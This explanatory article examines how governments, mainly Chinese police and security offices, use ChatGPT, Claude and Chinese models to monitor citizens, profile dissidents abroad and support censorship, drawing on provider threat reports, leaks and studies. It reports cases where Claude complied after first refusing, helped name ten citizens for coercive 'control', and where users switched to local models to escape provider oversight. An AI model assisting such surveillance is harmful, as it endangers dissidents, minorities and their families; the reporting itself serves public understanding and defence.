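# How governments use AI assistants to monitor, persuade and control their own citizens

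## What language models add to a state's control of its citizens

Governments in several countries use language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT, to follow what their citizens think, write propaganda aimed at them and compile files on people who object. Some states build their own systems, while others have opened accounts with commercial products. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the assistant Claude, documents such accounts for police and security offices in China. States watched, persuaded and punished their critics long before language models existed. The models mainly reduce the skilled labour this work takes, so their importance depends on whether a shortage of labour was holding a state back, as it was for some parts of the work.

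A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write new text. With further training, it can follow instructions to translate a page, summarise a thousand comments or write computer code. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study of China for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, distinguishes these generative systems from the AI of the 2010s, which sorted existing data into categories or predicted outcomes. A language model can mark a post as risky, as the older systems could, and can also give a reason and draft a memo about it.

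A general-purpose assistant is a language model that a company offers for any text or coding task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or the Chinese DeepSeek. The provider is the company that develops the model and offers access to it. As long as requests pass through the provider's service, its staff can look for misuse and close accounts. They can't do this with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. They also can't see how a model is used in on-premises deployment, where the customer runs it on its own machines. For example, a consultant used Claude to write a surveillance platform for the Malian state intelligence service, but the platform itself ran on local models and stayed in service after Anthropic banned the account.

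### Persuading, measuring, and going after people

Political scientists had already classified the ways governments control information before language models arrived. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, divides a regime's methods into suppression, which makes information difficult or dangerous to get and spread, and production, which increases the supply of information the regime prefers. Monitoring supports both, because officials use it to decide what to delete, whom to target and which messages to push.

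States put language models to three uses that fit this map fairly well. One is persuading the public, through articles, fake commenters or a chatbot that gives the official version of events. States can also use cheap text to silence critics. Talgatova describes "flooding", in which a regime leaves critical posts up but buries them under distracting or friendly material.

Another use of language models is measuring public opinion, so that officials know which grievances are spreading and where. Elected governments measure public opinion too, and often should. China's public opinion monitoring (*yuqing*) goes further by grading and reporting online sentiment so that officials can manage it.

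The remaining use is finding particular people and acting against them, whether by deleting their posts, questioning them or threatening their relatives. This can be technically very close to measuring opinion. For example, a table of complaints about a housing project also identifies the complainants if it includes their account names.

### Word lists and twenty thousand moderators

The older way of doing this is best known from employees of Chinese internet companies, which carry out much of the state's censorship. Lu's *I helped build ByteDance's censorship machine* records the account of a pseudonymous former worker at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. In early 2020 ByteDance employed about 20,000 moderators for content in China. The state internet regulator sent it instructions, on some days more than a hundred. Software transcribed livestreams and,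 with some help from language-processing models, checked the transcripts against a long, constantly changing list of sensitive words, names and dates. When a listed term came up, a moderator received the clip and the transcript and decided whether to cut the stream.

These filters catch words but miss hints. A moderator at another large platform told the independent outlet Mang Mang, in an interview that ChinaFile published in English, that "concentration camp" was acceptable on its own and sensitive only in combination with "Xinjiang", the home region of the Uyghur minority. A filter can easily detect that pair of words, but it has more trouble detecting a question such as why Chiang Kai-shek did not assassinate Mao Zedong when he had the chance. The moderator saw nothing wrong with that question and deleted it only because his superiors insisted. He also spent time looking for new puns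 and homophones and reporting them to his superiors so that the company could add them to the filter.

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 and 2014 that Chinese censors concentrated on posts connected with collective action, rather than on every complaint. Talgatova traces the large-scale study of the subject to their work. Later researchers found that censors also targeted attacks on the Party's right to rule. So a censor has to judge what a sentence might lead to, which for a long time only a person could do.

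Censors were also limited by the languages they understood. ByteDance's moderators did not understand Uyghur, so they warned livestreamers who spoke it to switch to Mandarin and cut off those who didn't, whatever they were talking about. Moderators repeatedly asked for an algorithm that would recognise Uyghur and end the stream automatically. The company decided against it, partly because it had too little Uyghur data.

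### From collection to action

Suppose an office wants a daily account of what people at home and abroad are writing about an anniversary that the government would like them to forget. The work runs through six steps, and a language model can join at any of them:

1. Collect the material. The model does not have to do this itself, but it can write the code that gathers posts and articles.
2. Translate it.
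3. Classify each item by subject, and perhaps by the author's apparent location and politics.
4. Score the items for political sensitivity, so that the worst reach the top of the pile.
5. Write the report, in the template and vocabulary that superiors expect.
6. Propose action, which might be a counter-message, a deletion or a list of people for the police to summon.

The savings from language models come from desk work, from translation to the finished report, which used to require people with both foreign languages and political training. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) attributes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustained surveillance to AI. Anthropic's account of a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to one office is consistent with this. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told the news site Axios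 that AI makes such surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

Collecting data and acting on the results still depend on access and authority. Anyone can scrape public posts, but call records and private messages require a telephone company's cooperation or a break-in, and attaching a legal name to an account usually requires a state registry. A recommendation has no effect until somebody with authority carries it out. One Chinese operation in Anthropic's report picked out targets with family still in Xinjiang, but only the security services inside China could use that detail to apply pressure.

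Savings on desk work may not make the whole system cheaper. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, considers it an open question whether AI has reduced China's total spending on "stability maintenance" (*weiwen*), the party-state's term for preventing and suppressing unrest and dissent. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on it in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion.

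Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that software cannot predict who is a dissident well, however good it becomes, because active dissidents are rare. Suppose one person in ten thousand is a real opponent and a system judges 99 per cent of people correctly. In a city of a million, it would find 99 of the 100 opponents but also flag about 10,000 other people, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. Police could act on every alert and make new enemies, or check each one and lose the speed the system was meant to provide. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more opponents.

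The arithmetic is sound, but it matters most when a state searches its whole population for unknown opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect. Nearly all the surveillance cases that Anthropic describes are closer to this easier problem, since they concern exiles, minorities and dissidents whom the governments had long been targeting. A language model might also shorten the queue of alerts by reading each one before an officer does, but its mistakes would then go into the file, and a tired officer may not catch them.

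A related objection is that people under repression watch their words, so a model can learn little about real dissent from what they write. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". His paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* concludes that more repression leaves less useful information to train on. Yang tested the idea with 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a working political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023).

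General-purpose models are probably less affected by this, because their training text includes much uncensored material, but it is hard to say how much less. Law points out that political talk inside China often differs from that on foreign platforms, and that in academic simulations foreign data did not make up for the bias. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that Chinese companies still need people for cultural and political judgement, although they expect that need to shrink. They also found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models were too weak in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan for this kind of monitoring. The Chinese state is paying to close that gap.

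### The "AI-tocracy" study

The main measurement of whether AI helps an autocracy predates the present generation of models and concerns facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether Chinese local governments buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether the purchases then reduce it. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from the world's news. From almost three million government contracts, they selected those with 7,837 facial-recognition firms, including 28,023 for police and other public security work.

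Unrest led to purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its public security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the following quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists repeated the estimate using only the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

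Showing that the technology works was harder. Police buy it where there is trouble, so a plain comparison could make it look as if the cameras caused the protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether the same protest-friendly weather produced less unrest where the police already owned more AI. Leaving out the controls, their equation was:

unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock)

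β₃ measures how much the existing AI dampens the effect of the weather on unrest. The estimates were 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃. A one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the stock of AI was average, and by 0.69, a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation higher. Where police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI, the weather's effect was reduced by about half. AI held by public hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce the effect, and neither did cameras without AI.

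The estimate of −0.23 is not very precise. In the simplest version of the model it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest conventional threshold, though its significance is stronger once the model allows for population. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. They also found that within two years of winning its first contract following unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have. The paper's title refers to this loop, in which AI protects the regime and is advanced by its orders.

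These numbers may not apply to language models, because facial recognition compares a face in a street with a picture on file, whereas a language model has to interpret what somebody meant. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, but a larger share of the recruits were desk officers, presumably because the departments needed them to analyse the output. Language models do desk work, so they might remove this need for extra desk officers, though that is a guess nobody has tested. Repeating the study for language models would be difficult, because an officer who subscribes to a chatbot or downloads an open-weight model may leave no contract to count, and figures on street protest in China do not capture the silencing of an exile in Vancouver.

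### Where the evidence comes from

Without such measurements, most of what anyone knows about how states use language models comes from individual cases. The most detailed are in threat reports, in which a provider describes misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. The provider can read the requests and the model's answers, which outside investigators almost never can, but it sees only its own service and chooses what to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones and says they are not typical, so nobody can work out from them how common the practice is. It often has to infer who was behind an account, and it states how confident it is. Anthropic could see that Claude had helped to name ten private citizens for "control", the Chinese security apparatus's word for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring, but it could not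 tell from chat records whether officers carried out any such measures. Klein told Axios that some users move to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards become too much trouble, and the company can't see what they do there.

Leaked files can reveal what a state or its contractor never meant to publish, such as the training data of a Chinese censorship system. Law draws on an analysis of leaked material about exported Chinese surveillance technology, in which AI flagged suspicious users and human analysts reviewed the alerts. However, a leak shows a system at only one point in time, and often does not show who ran it or whether it ever went into regular use.

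Procurement records show what an office wanted and what it agreed to pay, but they omit secret purchases and give little evidence of how well the technology works. Vendors have reason to exaggerate, and Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that sellers of surveillance technology may overstate its reliability to governments too.

Court papers can reveal contract terms and sworn statements, though mostly on points the parties dispute. They are less useful where the state edits the record. Talgatova cites research by Liebman and colleagues on the selective deletion of criminal cases from China's public database of judgments.

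Academic audits have the advantage that other researchers can repeat them. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian tendencies and found that a simple authoritarian system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user types) greatly strengthened those tendencies in all but two. The country a model came from did not predict the result. Such an audit measures what a model will write for a researcher, but cannot establish that any ministry has given it such instructions. That requires an internal document, such as the manual in which a Chinese state security bureau told its staff how to make Claude play an intelligence analyst serving the state.

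## Chinese police and security offices on ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, does not allow access from China, and Anthropic does not offer Claude there. Chinese officials and contractors have used both anyway, some of them through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from. Between February 2025 and September 2026, the two companies published findings about such accounts. The ChatGPT users were mostly writing proposals, sales pitches and progress reports about surveillance, while the Claude users were using it to carry out surveillance day after day. Rapid adoption probably explains part of this difference.

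### A protest monitor and its sales pitch

The earliest case is a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned and then described in its *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025). OpenAI places the users in China in large part because they wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland business hours. They seem to have typed their requests by hand, and several people may have shared one account.

Their main project was the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to descriptions ChatGPT wrote for it, the tool took in posts and comments from platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, picked out discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the findings to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that such findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching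 protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. If that was true, the tool served transnational repression, meaning a state's surveillance, intimidation or silencing of exiles and diaspora communities.

ChatGPT helped with the pitch and the code, but OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on its models. One user was debugging code that relied mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The code accessed the model through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone used the code.

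The debugging suggests that the software existed, but the sales pitch is poor evidence that it worked or that any embassy read its reports. The same account also produced what looked like an end-of-year performance review, in which the user took credit for writing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) for clients in China. The user sounds more like a contractor's employee than a police officer, though OpenAI does not name an employer.

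The group also used ChatGPT for smaller tasks. ChatGPT translated and analysed screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, and wrote short comments about dissident organisations, notably Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. OpenAI could not find the comments online.

OpenAI mentions no refusals in this case. There may have been none, since proofreading a brochure and fixing a bug are usually harmless. In its later report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI puts translation, code changes and similar requests in a "gray zone", and says its investigators look for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange alone.

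A few months later, Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) described another China-linked group that used ChatGPT for what looked like marketing materials, which advertised fake social media campaigns and the recruitment of intelligence sources.

### Proposals for a "probe" and a Uyghur warning system

The cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) involved users with closer ties to the government. One user asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for political, ethnic and religious content and for what the user called extremist speech.

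Another user, who OpenAI thought was likely connected to a government entity, asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when "Uyghur-related" and "high-risk" people were travelling. The proposal did not define this category further. ChatGPT helped write the general proposal, but the user never asked it to build the system. OpenAI could not establish whether any Chinese office had used this tool or the probe.

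A few users tried to investigate particular critics. One asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT refused these requests, but ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the funding sources or the organisers' names. A different user had it find and summarise each day's news of interest to China, including coverage of the Tiananmen Square anniversary and the Dalai Lama's birthday. OpenAI compares this to how people used to use search engines.

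Based on activity on its own service, OpenAI said these uses looked like separate people using ChatGPT rather than large-scale adoption by an organisation. It cautioned that it had published only a selection of the accounts it banned, a "limited snapshot" of how people in this setting use AI.

The label of individual use describes how people used ChatGPT and doesn't show that they were acting for themselves. A plan to match transport bookings with police records is institutional work, whoever owns the account. OpenAI does not serve China, so a Chinese ministry could not have adopted ChatGPT through an ordinary contract. An official who wanted to use it had to get access alone, which would look like individual use to OpenAI even if the official's superiors knew about it.

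### A police official's progress reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign against Takaichi was a small part of the activity the report describes.

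The same user had been using ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations", a programme aimed especially at Chinese dissidents and critics of the Communist Party around the world. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* quotes CNN's description of ChatGPT as "a journal" in which the operative kept track of covert work. The operations themselves took place outside ChatGPT, and the material OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models.

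According to one draft, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other updates mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The user described thousands of accounts, millions of posts on Chinese networks, and tens of thousands more on over 300 foreign platforms. The reports referred to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing people.

Many of these efforts combined online activity with action offline. In one report, police arrested and interrogated a young woman in China whom they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters online as if someone else had made them. The user also described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. Abroad, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a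 dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. A security official also spoke of forging documents from a US county court to get a social media platform to remove content, but nobody completed the attempt.

How much of this should one believe? OpenAI's investigators searched for traces that anyone can find online, and several of the user's claims fitted what they found:

- The user described a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, complete with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. The Chinese service of Voice of America had reported just such a wave of posts in August 2023.
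- The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, another critic, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. By 29 November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up imitations of it.
- The user mentioned fake accounts on Bluesky, a rival to X, which operators had set up in dissidents' names before the dissidents could move there. Investigators found five that appeared to impersonate Hui, all created on 5 December 2024.
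- The status report on Takaichi gave a rare hashtag, which OpenAI then found in small quantities on several platforms, starting in late October 2025.

A match of this kind shows that someone carried out the activity and that the user knew about it. It is weaker evidence that the user's own colleagues were responsible, and OpenAI makes this point about an X account that had posted Jie's obituary. The hashtag is the strongest evidence, because hardly anyone else would have had reason to know it. The user's claims are the only evidence for the posters, the interrogation and the false immigration officers.

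Officials have reason to exaggerate their results when writing for their superiors, which makes an unflattering figure in one update more credible. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, about 0.3 per cent, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The direct harassment may have had more effect. The user said that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI warns against taking these claims lightly, although Hui and others the user named were still active at the end of November.

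According to the updates, the programme also used other AI models, mainly open-weight ones run on local machines, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. A monthly report listed the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and an image-recognition system among those the provincial teams had tried. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is right, the organisation was using ChatGPT to edit its writing and already used other models for surveillance.

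Another set of accounts looked more like a police office doing routine work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) mainly covers propaganda aimed at foreigners, but some of the users it describes had broader duties and wanted "public opinion risk assessments" of protests, petitioning, school-bullying incidents, crowd movements in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. They used the vocabulary of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

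They also asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would follow "key persons" on social media, collect "harmful" information from them, download their videos for analysis and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it. Another group of users, probably employees of a private company that served provincial governments, asked for insults aimed at Li Ying. Li, known online as "Teacher Li", is a dissident abroad who posts protest footage and censored news from China. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

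### Three accounts for "stability maintenance"

Anthropic's report, published on 10 September 2026, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking and scams. Its chapter on surveillance covers January to July 2026. Anthropic gives each group of users a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for people who misuse AI.

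GTG-14021, the most informative case on ordinary Chinese policing, consists of three accounts that Anthropic ties to a municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. (China's public security organs are its police, while state security is its intelligence service, and both have local branches.) The users of all three accounts worked on "stability maintenance". They looked for citizens who were likely to file official grievances, so that officials could intercept them first, and tracked rights defenders and the "key persons" on police watchlists.

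The cyber police unit had gone furthest in automating the work. It used Claude Code, which lets Claude write and run programs and carry out multi-step tasks, and "skills", which are reusable instructions for recurring jobs. With these it built a routine that extracted material through a web browser, queried a government surveillance database, wrote a daily report on politically sensitive incidents and sent it to supervisors. The operation monitored Teacher Li's X account, among others. The users were also trying to build a dashboard for domestic monitoring and ran a live test of it.

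The working connection to a government surveillance database links this account more closely to the state than any of the drafting that OpenAI described. Such a connection is much harder to fake than police jargon or a claim to have a government client, like the one the "Peer Review" users made.

The list of ten came from the student's account. Claude refused to take in and write up a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but the student later obtained working guidance from Claude that named ten private Chinese citizens as targets for "control" and sorted them by what the authorities should do. The authorities were to stop some from petitioning, call others in for a "talk" (the state's term for a coercive summons), and closely monitor the movements and communications of the rest.

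Anthropic's account is unclear about who chose the ten. In one passage the student identified them as targets, and in another Claude's guidance named them. Claude may have picked the names from incident reports, or it may only have assigned categories to people the student already had in mind. The first would be much worse, because a language model would have been deciding which citizens deserved police attention. A student's use of Claude is also weaker evidence of official practice than a serving officer's would be. Anthropic calls the user a student in one place and a "police academic" in another.

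The state security bureau focused mainly on critics abroad. Every day it collected material from a fixed list of civil society outlets and turned it into a "situational awareness" briefing in the government's template. The briefings treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as "hostile forces". The bureau also used Claude to profile particular activists and organisations.

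Anthropic considers the bureau's requests for information about places the most serious. The bureau wanted the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and details of screenings at the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic calls this "pre-operational" intelligence, the kind someone gathers before sending people to a location. March routes are often public, and an agent could have found most of this with a search engine. But the requests show an interest in who attends, which a summary of the news would not require. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), a commentary by researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats to civil society, cautions that Anthropic's report does not prove that such scouting led to any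 physical attack.

The bureau then described this workflow in its manual on AI use. This is the best evidence in either company's reports that a Chinese security office, and not just individual employees, had begun to adopt an American model, because people write manuals for their colleagues to use. It does not show how many colleagues followed the manual.

Anthropic gives no confidence level for its attribution of GTG-14021, though it does in some other cases. It writes that it "believes" the actor to be associated with a municipal cyber police unit and that it "found links" to the student and the bureau. One link is a commercial VPN exit point that two of the three cases shared. Many customers can use the same exit point, so this would be weak evidence on its own. The shared vocabulary, the official templates and the database are stronger evidence. The claim that these were security personnel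 therefore seems better supported than the claim that the three accounts belonged to one campaign.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's safeguards worked unevenly across the three accounts. In one case Claude complied after first refusing, and in another it complied over many sessions without being stopped.

### Thirty articles a day

The users of GTG-14022 used Claude to monitor public opinion. They told it to play a senior "emergency public opinion analyst" for the Chinese government and gave it between 15 and a little over 30 foreign news articles a day, gathered from X, YouTube, Telegram, Facebook and the Chinese platform Weibo. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity, rewrote it in approved language and formatted it as a restricted briefing for officials.

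Exact language rules changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. The briefings listed dissidents, ethnic minorities, religious organisations, labour and student activists and foreign media as threats to stability. Some included recommendations for particular ministries, or enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. Much of the process ran automatically in Claude's code execution environment, and the users kept an operating manual with numbered versions.

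Anthropic has medium confidence that the user in this case was a contractor with government clients and not a state body. It has high confidence that two groups of accounts, which shared infrastructure, belonged to the same actor. It is least certain about the clients, but thinks they were probably connected to state security or to the Communist Party bodies for propaganda and "united front" work, which involves co-opting or pressuring groups outside the party.

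One person who reads English could get through thirty articles in a working day, so the contractor probably saved one trained analyst's salary. Anthropic takes the daily volume as a sign of bureaucratic rather than occasional use, which seems right, though the regularity is better evidence of this than the quantity. Anthropic found no novel capability in the case and considers it notable only for how Claude fitted into an existing bureaucracy.

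### Files on clergy and believers

GTG-14020 is the religious-affairs intelligence unit that had shrunk to a single office. With Claude, the office produced thousands of investigations a month. One operator seems to have run four streams of work at once, giving Claude sources in several languages and getting back Chinese-language dossiers, daily digests and investigative "clue reports".

The subjects included Catholic cardinals in Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong and its media. Some were private people, including a college instructor at a Falun Gong-affiliated institution. Each template had sections for the person's activities connected with China, scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a united front term for leverage that officials can exploit. The operators collected birth dates, birthplaces, dates of immigration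 and social media accounts, as well as floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings.

The operators told Claude to write all this from "China's standpoint", calling the Tibetan administration an "illegal separatist administration" and Falun Gong an "evil cult", the state's official designation. Anthropic reports no refusal in this case.

Anthropic again gives no confidence level for its attribution. It "believes" the accounts were linked to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. It cites signs that the users were in China, document types that belong to state security offices, and a list of targets that matched the priorities of the religious-affairs and united front bodies. One user also said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, which may be untrue, though the user had little to gain by lying. The figure of thousands of investigations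 is harder to interpret, because an "investigation" may be anything from a paragraph on a parish priest to a full dossier.

Anthropic is least sure who was behind GTG-14010, an operation that went beyond producing documents. The user, who knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria, and had Claude draft messages in Syrian dialect and translate replies as they arrived. The user also planned to silence journalists of the Uyghur diaspora, especially at the *Uyghur Post*, through mass complaints to platforms and networks of automated accounts. Claude declined several requests, including ones for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas, but carried out much of the rest. Anthropic treats the operation as aligned with the Chinese government, but has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state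 security body itself.

### Adoption over time, or a different view

Users typically asked ChatGPT for a document about surveillance, while a person or another program carried out the surveillance itself. Claude was used for part of the surveillance work: it read the material, graded it and wrote the morning's report.

Some of this is probably a change over time. The "Peer Review" users typed their requests by hand, and Anthropic first released Claude Code in the same month that OpenAI reported on them, so a daily pipeline like the cyber police unit's would have been much harder to build a year earlier. OpenAI's cases also changed in this direction, from sales pitches in early 2025 to an official's regular reports and then to risk assessments of protests and petitions. Differences between the two companies cannot explain that shift, because all of these cases come from OpenAI. But OpenAI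 may only have become better at finding such users, or more interested in publishing reports about them.

The dates support the account of progress less well when the two companies are compared. OpenAI published the "key persons" request in June 2026, midway through the period when Anthropic was finding automated briefings and a bureau with its own manual. Users with similar vocabularies and duties were at very different stages on the two services at about the same time.

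They may have been at different stages only in their use of the model that the provider could see. The "Peer Review" code used Llama in early 2025, and the provincial teams in the "cyber special operations" had reportedly tried DeepSeek and Qwen by late that year. If an office runs its monitoring on local machines and uses ChatGPT only for paperwork, OpenAI will see only the paperwork, however advanced the monitoring is. An official with 300 colleagues will then look like one person who wants help with a monthly report. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes the operations behind that official's account as a "maturing bureaucratized system", months after OpenAI had called the October users individual. The two descriptions are compatible because the bureaucracy was using other models.

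Refusals could also have affected which assistant people used. Those who received a bland 500-word answer about data storage had a reason to try another assistant, just as some users, according to Sabin, left Claude for open-source models. The published cases don't establish that ChatGPT is stricter than Claude, because neither company reports how often its model refused or complied in similar conversations in China, and the reports don't include accounts that nobody detected.

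Outside researchers also cannot tell whether use is rising or providers are detecting more of it. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Citizen Lab commentary, Pundyk and colleagues think that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations, but the companies publish no standardised reports to compare. Distinguishing the two explanations would be much easier if each provider published a yearly count of operations, using the same categories and some measure of how hard it had looked.

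Until something like that exists, the difference in what each company could see seems the better explanation for most of the gap, with automation a real but smaller change. OpenAI says it does not know why operators in China chose American AI when Chinese models were available. They do not seem to have needed the most capable systems, since every surveillance case in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved the stronger Fable or Mythos. Much of this work is routine translation, grading and drafting, so an office could probably do a good part of it on a downloaded Chinese model, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would see it.

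## China's own models in censorship and opinion monitoring

No American company can revoke an office's access to a Chinese model, and outside researchers have no threat reports on how these models are used, so they have relied on an unsecured server, a contractor's leaked files, tenders, job advertisements and officials' announcements. These sources vary greatly in how much they prove.

### A prompt on an unsecured server

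Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the server, which had links to the Chinese search and AI company Baidu. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analyses a small portion of the server's data. Global Voices puts the total at 300 GB, with 133,000 pieces of content. The articles dated from roughly February to December 2024 and ranged from state media announcements to sensational posts by individual bloggers.

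Each article came with the same prompt. Whoever wrote it addressed the model as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management", told it to read the whole text and choose one of 38 categories, and said the purpose was to filter information for public opinion monitoring. The model had to answer in JSON, which other programs can read directly. An ordinary chatbot can do this job. When China Media Project pasted the prompt and an article into Baidu's Ernie Bot, the chatbot returned a label in the right form.

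Many of the 38 categories were mundane, such as culture and sports. The prompt gave the highest priority to military matters, "social developments" and "current affairs developments". Social developments included social problems, emergencies and "livelihood contradictions", meaning disputes over people's living conditions. One article in the data advised families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge, and another reported on a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses. Taiwan's political situation, listed under current affairs, was the only specific example in any category.

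The prompt was for sorting articles by subject, not for judging whether they were hostile, though Global Voices treats the dataset as a sign of automated censorship. A friendly bulletin about Indian and Chinese soldiers on the Himalayan border counted as military news of interest, as did a since-deleted article that called the region around North Korea a "powder keg". The sorting was also inconsistent, with articles about officials sentenced for corruption appearing under both social developments and current affairs. Any decision to delete an article would have come later, from another program or a person.

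The 133,000 labelled items may have been examples for training a filter rather than a record of what a filter had caught. Running a large model on every post is expensive, so a company can use one to label a large sample and then train a smaller, cheaper program on the results. China Media Project describes the prompt as part of this kind of data labelling, and cites a state television report that machines already do about 60 per cent of labelling.

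The evidence for a link to the state is circumstantial. China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from Baidu. The server was linked to Baidu, but Baidu also sells cloud services, so the data could belong to a customer. China Media Project also found no regulations that used the three priority categories. Public opinion monitoring is the state's own term, but companies also sell the service to corporate brands. The priorities are the best evidence of a link, since a brand has little reason to put military news first. They make a government purpose likely, but they do not identify a customer or show that anyone ran the system on live posts.

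### Jokes that a word list misses

Censorship word lists can become very long. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) counted more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms available in China. These rules work well once the censors know the phrase. During a military parade in September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke containing the Chinese word for immortality, but the colleague never received it. The same thing happened when a second user tried the phrase, and censors could have blocked both messages by adding one word to a list.

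If someone writes instead that a certain old gentleman in Beijing is looking for a generous young donor, a keyword list will miss it unless the censors block "donor" everywhere. A language model processes each word in the context of the others, and it learned in training which people and events tend to be mentioned together, so it may connect the old gentleman with Xi.

A model can only recognise the joke if it has information about the conversation. A model whose training ended before September 2025 has none, so somebody has to notice that people are making the joke before an operator can add a sentence of background to the prompt. The model can then recognise many versions of the joke that nobody listed in advance.

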